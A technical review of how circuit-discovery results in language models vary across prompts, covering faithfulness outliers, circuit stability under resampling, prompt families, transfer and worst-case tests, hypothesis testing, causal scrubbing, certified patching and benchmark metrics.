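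Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider the extreme scores largely harmless. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the faithfulness score from 1. To rule out a mismatch between an average circuit and individual prompts, they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. One task was subject-verb agreement, where "The books from the shelves" needs a plural verb and the counterfactual "The book from the shelves" needs a singular one. Most prompts of this form had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. On that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.267, while a larger one scored around 80.

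The extreme scores usually came from prompts where the full model's behaviour was close to zero. Unfaithfulness tended to be high on these prompts, but the gap before division between the circuit and the model tended to be small. This held for three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

Wu and colleagues add a reason why the circuit's share of the behaviour also falls on weak prompts. When the behaviour weakens, the contributions of the most important edges shrink a lot, while those of the many minor edges shrink much less. Suppose the edges in a circuit contribute 3.6 to the score on a strong prompt and the other edges contribute 0.4, so the circuit accounts for 90% of the total. On a weak prompt, both contributions might be 0.4. The circuit then accounts for only 50%, although it still misses the same 0.4.

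Denominators near zero explain the outliers well, but may not explain all the variation Miller and colleagues found. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is 3.56, so the middle half of the prompts probably includes many where the denominator is far from zero. Also, Wu and colleagues tested circuits found by automatic search, not the one Wang and colleagues built by hand. Plotting the raw gap against the full model's logit difference would show which prompts score poorly only because of the division.

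### From noisy effects to unstable circuits

The effects of single edges vary between prompts too. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. With attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

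Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so for an edge with a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.05 over 100 prompts. That is precise enough to show that the edge matters, but perhaps not to rank it. If a second edge had a true mean of 0.95, the same relative spread and independent errors, a sample of 100 prompts would put the two edges in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time. If the circuit has room for only one of them, which one is included depends on the prompts in the sample.

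To measure how much circuits change, Méloux and colleagues again used the Jaccard index $J$, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index is lower than the proportion of each circuit's edges that the other shares. If both circuits have the same number of edges, that proportion is $2J/(1+J)$, so an index of 0.561 means that they share 72% of their edges.

They varied the prompts by bootstrap resampling, generating fresh datasets, and paraphrasing. Each time, they searched for a circuit with EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages slopes between the two prompts. For the bootstrap, they drew 100 datasets from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

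| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Same, without subject-verb agreement | Mean circuit error | Same, without subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

The published averages cover different experiments. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts because the prompts were too simple, so the paraphrasing figures average over five combinations of model and task, while the other figures average over eight. The columns without subject-verb agreement use only the five combinations that all three rows share. On these five, circuits from paraphrased prompts have almost the same error as circuits from new datasets, whereas in the published averages they have half as much.

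Méloux and colleagues take the low overlap under bootstrap resampling as a sign that individual edges depend on the sample but the general mechanism survives a change of prompts. However, a new dataset of the same size and from the same source should change the averages about as much as a bootstrap sample does, so the runs probably differed in some other way, such as the size or make-up of the datasets. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit error was 0.66 under bootstrap resampling but only 0.15 with new datasets, which also suggests that the starting data differed.

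Some of the circuits matched the full model too poorly for their instability to mean much. In a comparison of seven search settings, the IOI circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had only 3 to 12 edges, and their outputs differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. One nine-edge circuit shared only one edge with a six-edge reference circuit, an overlap of 0.071. This might mean that the search found no working circuit under any of the settings, rather than that the model's mechanism is hard to identify. In contrast, the bootstrap circuits for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement were all identical, with an error of 0.08.

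### Reducing the noise in the estimate

Part of the instability comes from the gradient estimate, and a better estimate can reduce it. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, a modification of EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the counterfactual to the clean prompt in $K$ steps and record the slope $g_k$ of the metric with respect to an activation $a$ at each step. They combine the slopes differently:

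$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in the activation, which is accurate if the activation changes by the same amount at every step. CEAP multiplies each slope by the change that happened at that step. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the slope is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where the slope is 5. EAP-IG gives 1 × 3 = 3, because it applies the steep slope to half the change. CEAP gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

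When the metric is a sum of separate branches, the CEAP score, calculated with fine enough steps, equals the exact effect of patching each branch. CEAP therefore always ranks the branches correctly in this case, while Wu and colleagues prove that EAP-IG does not always do so. Real models aren't such sums, so the proof supports CEAP but doesn't guarantee its rankings in practice.

The experiments compared CEAP with EAP-IG by finding a circuit on each of four 1,000-prompt samples from a dataset of about 10,000, then measuring the overlap between all six pairs of circuits. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, with similar faithfulness. The comparison was run separately for each sentence template. A better estimate can't remove the variation caused by the model processing different templates differently.

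### Prompts that use different mechanisms

Suppose that half the prompts in a dataset follow one template and half follow another, and that noising three edges has these effects:

| Edge | First template | Second template | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| C | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A two-edge circuit would consist of A and B, although the model never uses both on the same prompt, and would leave out C, the only edge that matters on every prompt. If only 10% of the prompts came from the second template, the means would be −1.8 for A, −0.2 for B and −0.8 for C. The circuit would then leave out B, the most important edge for prompts from that template.

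Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created such a mixture on purpose. They combined addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads which object is in each of several boxes and has to name the one in a particular box. They kept the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured faithfulness on each task, where 1 is a perfect match:

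| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone, so it's impossible to tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. The combination is visible in its edges, only 28% of which appear in both single-task circuits. Another 15% appear only in the addition circuit, and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit.

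Prompts can depend on different circuits even within what researchers consider a single task. Rai, Geva and Yao made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, subject matter or complexity, and tested whether the circuit for one variant was still faithful on another. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits passed this test on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. The test counts any loss of faithfulness larger than the sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on the first item and 0.27 on the eighth.

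### Families of prompts

Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts, then compared every pair of circuits. The prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

The prompt pairs may explain part of this. In "The book from the shelves", the model has to carry the subject's number from an earlier word to the last one. In "The books that the child", the next verb belongs to "child", which is the last word. The counterfactuals change "book" in the first case and "child" in the second, so an edge that carries information between positions could matter for the first template but not the second.

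The templates in this experiment formed just two clear groups, so Wu and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. Even endlessly many templates may rely on only a few mechanisms.

Which prompt differences change the circuit depends on the model. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a circuit for each IOI prompt that the model got right. Their method, ACC++, looks for the signals from earlier components that make an attention head attend to a particular token, and keeps those whose removal would lower that attention below a threshold. It doesn't patch activations from another prompt. They used 15 wordings, each in both name orders (ABBA and BABA). In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into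 two groups by name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed more and smaller groups, which matched the wording.

The two groups in GPT-2 small use many of the same heads. Both include the name mover 9.9, but the signals that direct its attention are very different. On BABA prompts, four earlier heads mark the indirect object as the second item in a pair, and that mark directs 9.9's attention. On ABBA prompts, the indirect object comes first, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. If they are right, averaging the effect of patching 9.9 over both name orders would correctly show that the head matters but hide that it finds the name in two ways. This difference might also help explain why the hand-built circuit scores higher on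 BABA prompts, though nobody has tested this.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* links such families to errors. It splits addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. It keeps a score for every edge instead of choosing which edges belong to a circuit, and compares the edge rankings between subtasks by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical. Grouping subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 gives about five families. In one family the first number is much longer than the second, and in another the reverse is true.

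Addition gives the same answer in either order, so a model with a single general procedure should use the same edges for both orders. Its accuracy should also be the same, but swapping the lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The paper suggests a possible causal link between unstable circuits and poor generalisation, but the evidence is only a correlation. The number of families also depends on the threshold, with one family at 0.4 and most of the separate families appearing between 0.58 and 0.79. A rank correlation over more than 79,000 edges also gives the order of the unimportant edges as much weight as the order of the important ones.

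### Grouping prompts before averaging

Researchers who know the templates can average effects separately for each one. If they don't know which differences between prompts matter, they can group the prompts by their patching effects. Rai, Geva and Yao score every edge on every prompt, keep the edges that account for 99% of each prompt's total score, and cluster prompts with similar sets of edges. They then run a circuit search on each cluster.

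This worked well on mixtures of different tasks, where every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Within a task, it also separated the two variants in each of the seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of these pairs, the circuits from different clusters were clearly faithful to different variants. Random groups of prompts showed a similar boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai, Geva and Yao therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses about the mechanisms. The clusters also depend on the gradient estimates, so prompts could end up in different groups because the estimate is wrong for some of them.

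### Reporting the average

A dataset result is easier to judge if the paper includes the following:

1. The distribution of per-prompt effects, with the median, the quartiles and the share of prompts where the effect has the opposite sign.
2. The order of averaging for any ratio, along with the averages before division and the number of prompts where the denominator is negative or close to zero.
3. Separate results for each template and each order of names. If they disagree, the overall mean mostly reflects the proportions in the dataset.
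4. A bootstrap interval for each mean. The researcher resamples the prompts many times, recalculates the mean each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
5. For a circuit, the mean Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error when the whole search is repeated on resampled data.

The bootstrap can also show that an average depends on a few prompts. The three prompts from the start of this section have ratios of 75%, 75% and 500%, the last from the weak prompt. Three draws with replacement omit the weak prompt in 30% of cases and include it once in 44%, twice in 22% and three times in 4%. In these four cases, the mean of ratios is 75%, 217%, 358% and 500%, respectively, while the ratio of means is 75%, 85%, 114% and 500%. The ratio of means is therefore 75% or 85% in about three-quarters of the samples.

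If many prompts share a template, resampling individual prompts shows only how much the result would vary with other prompts from the same templates. Resampling whole templates better estimates how much it would vary with new templates, if there are enough to resample.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement met this threshold. Small circuits can miss it by differing in a single edge. If two circuits have eight edges each and share seven, their index is 7/9, or 0.78. The index also doesn't measure whether a circuit reproduces the full model's output. On subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B had an index of 0.80 across new datasets, but its circuits gave a different output from the full model on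 77% of prompts.

Different circuits can have the same function, so a low index doesn't necessarily mean that the search has failed. The index also counts every edge equally, so it can't show whether the circuits share a core of edges or vary throughout. Reporting how often each edge appears does show this. When Méloux and colleagues varied the search settings for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in at least one of the 330 resulting circuits. About half of those 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and only seven appeared in more than 80%.

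## Testing a result on other prompts, metrics and uses

A patching result may reflect the model's mechanism, or only the prompts and score that the researcher chose. To find out which, the researcher changes one of those choices and checks whether the claim still holds. Five tests are common:

| Test | What the researcher does | What it can refute | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Draws new prompts from the same source | That the circuit explains more than its own sample | A shortcut that works on every prompt from that source |
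| Transfer | Runs a circuit on another kind of prompt | That one circuit serves both kinds or, if it transfers, that each kind needs its own | Different signals travelling along the same connections |
| Worst case | Looks for the prompts with the largest errors | That a good average holds for every prompt | Failures outside the prompts searched |
| Second metric | Scores the same runs differently | That the result is independent of the score | Errors that both metrics ignore |
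| Positive control | Repeats the procedure where a difference is known to exist | That the procedure can detect such a difference | Differences subtler than the known one |

### New names and new sentences

The simplest test is to change the words in the prompts while keeping the task the same. *MIB* has a private test set for IOI with names and objects that appear in none of its public prompts, so a circuit that depends on particular names should do worse there. New names can't expose a shortcut based on word order, because detecting one requires prompts with a different sentence pattern.

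*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried the hand-built IOI circuit on DoubleIO prompts, where the indirect object appears twice as well. An example would be "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a bottle of milk to". Both names now repeat, so the rule "output the name that does not appear again" gives no answer. Over 200 prompts of each kind, the logit differences were:

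| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |

The circuit does the task better than the full model on DoubleIO, which counts against it as an explanation of the model. Something outside the circuit weakens the model's answer when "Mary" repeats. The model also still prefers "Mary" on average, so the rule can't fully explain the model's behavior. Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts, but only on the full model.

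### Circuits for rare and common words

Transfer tests can also show that two circuits are more similar than they appear. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data.

In the copying task, each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. In each of four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, with word lengths matched between bands. A fifth condition, the control, samples from all four bands in proportion to frequency. The counterfactual prompt replaces the repeated five words with random ones from the same band, so there is nothing left to copy.

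They ran ACDC, the edge-removal algorithm, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three searches in each of the five conditions, each with fresh sequences, gave 75 circuits. Overlap in the table is the Jaccard index, and accuracy is the share of held-out prompts on which the circuit's top prediction is the target:

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
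|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

The circuits work almost as well on words of other frequencies as on words of the frequency they were found on, although their structure alone makes them look specialised. Circuits overlap slightly but reliably more within a condition than between conditions, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words are bigger. In the 1.4B model, only 27% of a circuit's edges on average appear in the circuits for all five conditions.

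The edges common to all five conditions retain only 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M. Most of the remaining edges look like accidents of the search. Of the edges found in only one condition, 87% to 93% turned up in just one of its three searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch phantom specialization, and suggest that when several routes suffice, small differences in the prompts determine which one the algorithm keeps.

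Their main summary figure is transfer efficiency. They start from the edges common to all conditions, add further edges from one condition's circuit, and compare the gains in accuracy:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{mean gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

Transfer efficiency ranges from 81% to 97%. The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition, but in all five models the gains match the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit. It also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing beyond the common edges. The added set therefore seems to include every edge in the full circuit that is not a common edge. If so, transfer efficiency restates the accuracies in the table above and is not separate evidence about edges found in only one condition.

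### How interchangeable the circuits are

Circuits transfer better in one direction than the other, which the averages don't show. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands score 92% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands score only 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. A second task, subject-verb agreement, supports their explanation, since circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Even if size explains the asymmetry, a circuit that fails on many more rare words can't fully replace one that handles them.

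They also patched the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched-in prompt at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. These figures are for the layer where patching worked best, which was the final layer in two of the models. By that depth the model may already have computed the answer, so patching could succeed even if the model computes it differently for each band.

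A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained for each circuit's own condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the counterfactual replacement values, because it vanished with zeros and was not statistically significant with means. But zeros reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, leaving little to compare. With means, the advantage in the 410M and 1B models was about 7 points, though too variable to be significant. The circuits may therefore still be weakly specialised.

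### Keeping more than the circuit

The same study compared two ways of running a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected and replaces the rest. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. If a circuit has ten selected connections, each from a different component with 50 outgoing connections, edge-level evaluation keeps 10 connections and source-level evaluation keeps 500.

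In the 1.4B model, the edges common to all conditions have an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, so a source-level test would make a badly incomplete set of edges look nearly perfect. The increase for these common edges is 85 points in the 1.4B model and 22 points in the 70M model. The full circuits of the larger models have far less room to rise because they already score 88% or more at edge level.

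It is safer to test a circuit at the level at which it is defined, so a circuit made of edges needs an edge-level test. Source-level scores can be higher or lower than edge-level scores, because the extra connections they include can carry information that helps or hurts the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend treating source-level scores as an upper bound, but Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored higher when they replaced edges than when they replaced whole components.

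### A control with two known routes

A search that finds no difference between conditions may be unable to detect one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue token, the model has to copy a word from the prompt, as in the main experiment. After another, it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. The same prompt can have either answer depending on the cue.

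Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads in the upper three layers impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, and disabling the MLPs there did the reverse. This established that the rules used different components before anyone searched for circuits. In all six models, the search then found the difference:

| Comparison | Overlap between circuits | Result of transfer |
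|---|---|---|
| Two searches for the same rule | 0.79 | 99.9% of the accuracy |
| Searches for different rules | 0.21 | No gain over the common edges |

Accuracy across rules was 58%. Since each answer competed only with the other rule's answer, that is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The control shows that the procedure can detect two almost separate routes, but not that it would detect a partial difference, such as one extra head that matters only for rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that the smallest advantage their transfer test could reliably detect is about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

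Results were similar in another 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement. The edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, and only one model showed a significant advantage, of 1.9 points, for a circuit's own band. The residual-stream patching and the source-level comparison were not repeated on this task.

Both tasks used one family of models, and ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together. This kind of transfer test also can't show what information an edge carries. Franco and colleagues' results suggest that head 9.9 finds the indirect object through different signals depending on the order of the names. If those signals travel along the same edge, a circuit containing that edge would transfer perfectly from one name order to the other, even though the mechanisms differ.

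### Worst-case prompts

A circuit can perform well on average and still fail badly on some prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in the IOI circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation. On some inputs from the original tasks, both circuits gave very different outputs from the full model, and their worst-case performance was far worse than their average.

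Some failures followed a pattern. The IOI circuit did badly on sentences with romantic contexts, which suggests that the model also uses the meaning of the sentence and that the circuit omits the part that handles it. The documentation circuit tended to pick up a parameter called "file" from the counterfactual prompt. This looks more like spoofing, in which the replacement values supply a wrong answer. A different counterfactual might therefore remove the failure without changing the circuit. Other failures had no visible pattern. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest including worst-case performance in the search for circuits.

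A single prompt where a circuit fails refutes the claim that the circuit explains the behaviour on every prompt, but not the claim that it usually does. The largest error found can only stay the same or grow as the researcher searches more prompts, so papers should report how many they searched, along with a high percentile of the error. KL divergence is better for measuring these errors than faithfulness ratios because the ratios' denominators can be near zero.

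### Hypothesis tests for circuits

How bad does a circuit have to be before we reject it? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, state three properties of an ideal circuit and test each one statistically:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the model on about half the prompts and lower on the other half.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
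- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its edges.

Two circuits that people had hard-coded into a model passed all three tests. The four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers did less well:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
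|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

For two circuits, Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

The test results depend on the number of prompts as well as on the circuit. The null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit is ideal, so a poor circuit can pass if there are too few prompts. The equivalence test also doesn't take into account the size of the difference. With enough prompts, a circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 below the model's would fail, but one whose logit difference is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass.

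For this reason, Shi and colleagues also compare circuits with random ones, and conclude that the published circuits are far from random parts of the model. This test is much easier to pass. All 75 copying circuits beat 100 random sets of edges of the same size, even though many of the circuits' edges were replaceable.

Testing edges one at a time can also miss redundancy. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example based on exclusive or, an operation under which two equal values cancel. Suppose that the model outputs $x_2$, and a circuit computes it as

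$$x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1$$

Removing any one of the three terms gives a wrong output, so each one seems necessary. But removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves $x_2$, which is the correct output.

### Causal scrubbing

The usual test of a circuit replaces all activations outside it. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, also replaces activations inside the circuit with ones from prompts that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. It therefore tests a claim about what information each component carries, as well as which components matter.

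Heimersheim and Nanda explain the idea with their hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, in which a head copies "Nobel" forward and a neuron combines it with "Peace":

1. Run the model on "Nobel Peace".
2. Replace the head's output with its output on "Nobel" followed by a random word. If the head carries only "Nobel", this shouldn't matter.
3. Replace the direct input from "Peace" with its value on a prompt where "Peace" follows a random word.
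4. Check whether the model still predicts "Prize".

If the head also carried information about the second word, step 2 would bring in the wrong word and the score could fall.

Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output from a sentence that had an unrelated name in the same position. This lowered the logit difference, which rules out the hypothesis that the heads carry only information about position.

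Passing the test is informative only if the hypothesis allows many replacements. A hypothesis that treated no two prompts as equivalent would allow none, so its score could never fall. A wrong hypothesis can also pass when scores are averaged, because replacements that raise the score on some prompts can cancel out those that lower it on others.

### Certified patching

All these tests use a finite number of prompts and replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit stays close to the model over a continuous range. For an input $x$, they require

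$$\|f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f_G(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}$$

Here $f_G(x)$ is the full model's output and $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ is the circuit's output when the components outside it have the values $\alpha$. The set $\mathcal{H}$ contains every value that these outside components can take as the input varies over a chosen range, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output, checks the condition for the whole range at once. The search starts with the full model and removes a component only if the guarantee still holds without it.

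They tested this on small image classifiers and compared it with searches that used zeros or means. The percentages show how often the resulting circuits met the condition:

| Image dataset | Zeros | Means | Certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 90 minutes |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 48 minutes |
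| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The ordinary searches took less than a second, and the circuits were about the same size. The certified method scores 100% by construction, so the failure rate of the ordinary searches is more informative. A circuit that matches the model when the components outside it are set to zero or to their means can stop matching it when those components take other values within their normal range.

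Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, and they tested no language models. Text also poses a problem that images don't, because most vectors in a continuous range around a token's embedding correspond to no token. Researchers who require a guarantee over that range might reject a circuit for failures that no prompt could cause.

### Performance or closeness to the model

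A circuit can fail to match the model because it does the task too well, as on the DoubleIO prompts. Whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. *MIB* accordingly has two scores, both based on

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. To avoid choosing one circuit size, the benchmark takes the circuit $C_k$ with a share $k$ of the model's edges and integrates over $k$:

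$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better, is for finding the components that help the model do the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best, is for finding everything that affects the behaviour, including components that work against the right answer.

Suppose one method's circuits have $f = 0.9$ at every size below the full model, and another's have $f = 1.3$ because they leave out harmful components. The second method has a better CPR (1.3 against 0.9) but a worse CMD (0.3 against 0.1, where lower is better). A researcher who wants to know why a model makes mistakes needs CMD, since a method can raise its CPR by leaving out the components that cause those mistakes.

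Both scores give very little weight to small circuits. The benchmark measures $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. A method that recovered nothing until it had every edge would get a CMD of about 0.75, with 0.5 from sizes up to half the model and 0.25 from the rest. The reported CMD for random rankings on IOI in GPT-2 small is also 0.75. Circuits with at most 1% of the edges account for only about 1% of the possible area. In GPT-2 small, these circuits have up to about 325 edges, and they are the ones a person could hope to interpret.

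Results from one model also may not hold in another. On IOI, ranking edges by exact patching gave the best CMD in GPT-2 small, 0.02, but a poor 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. The gradient method EAP-IG scored 0.03 in both. In a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, exact patching identified the true edges less well than random rankings did. *MIB* suggests that exact patching may have done worse because it is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many together.

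### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers also test a localisation by using it to edit the model. If patching shows where a model stores a fact, then changing the weights there should change the fact. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit. A successful edit seems to confirm that the tracing was right.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, argue that a successful edit at one location doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the behaviour could be changed only there, or whether another location would have been a better choice. They compared tracing and editing results directly and found that knowing where tracing located a fact was little help in predicting where editing it would work.

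One defence of tracing is that it has a different purpose from editing. Tracing is used to find activations that carry information the model already uses, while editing is used to find weights that can produce a new output. Suppose layer 6 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle" when the prompt mentions the Space Needle, and layer 10 adds nothing. Patching correctly identifies layer 6. But an editor can train layer 10 to add 5 to the logit of "Portland" on the same prompts, and the model will then answer "Portland", so the correct localisation doesn't predict where an edit can succeed.

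Another possible reply is that the tracing was inaccurate. Zhang and Nanda's results show that adding noise and measuring probability can exaggerate a peak in the middle layers, so more accurate localisation might better predict editing success. The measure of editing success could also be too lenient. In the example, layer 6 still promotes "Seattle", so the old answer might return when a question uses the fact indirectly. Editing layer 6 might work better on such questions.

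These replies justify using tracing to study the unedited model. But a researcher still can't infer from a successful edit that tracing found the right location, because the edit to layer 10 also succeeds. To support that inference, they would have to make the same edit at many locations and show that it works better where the patching effect is larger.

### Should the metrics agree?

Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice of metric to matter less when confirming a circuit than when searching for one. They argue that confirming a circuit is close to answering a yes-or-no question, so "all metrics should agree". This must be true if the circuit and the model give the same probabilities on every prompt, because any score computed from those probabilities is then the same for both.

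The circuits that researchers have found in trained models are only approximate, and different metrics often give different results for them. On DoubleIO prompts, the IOI circuit passes when tested on whether it ranks the right name higher, but fails when tested on whether it matches the model. In Lasy and colleagues' study of memorised text, the size of the smallest acceptable circuit likewise depended heavily on the final score. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest aiming for a circuit that restores, say, 90% of the performance, but a circuit that restores 90% on one metric may not do so on another.

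It is therefore better to treat agreement between metrics as a prediction and test it than to report only one metric. If two metrics disagree about a supposedly complete circuit, the circuit differs from the model in a way that at least one of them detects. Whether the difference matters depends on the claim. A circuit that scores 129% may still explain well what promotes the right name, but it doesn't fully explain how the model answers.

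Agreement between metrics is also limited evidence when they all score the same runs. With source-level evaluation, an incomplete set of edges could score well on accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence because the unselected connections improve all three. Only new runs with other prompts, other replacement values or edge-level evaluation can expose such an error.
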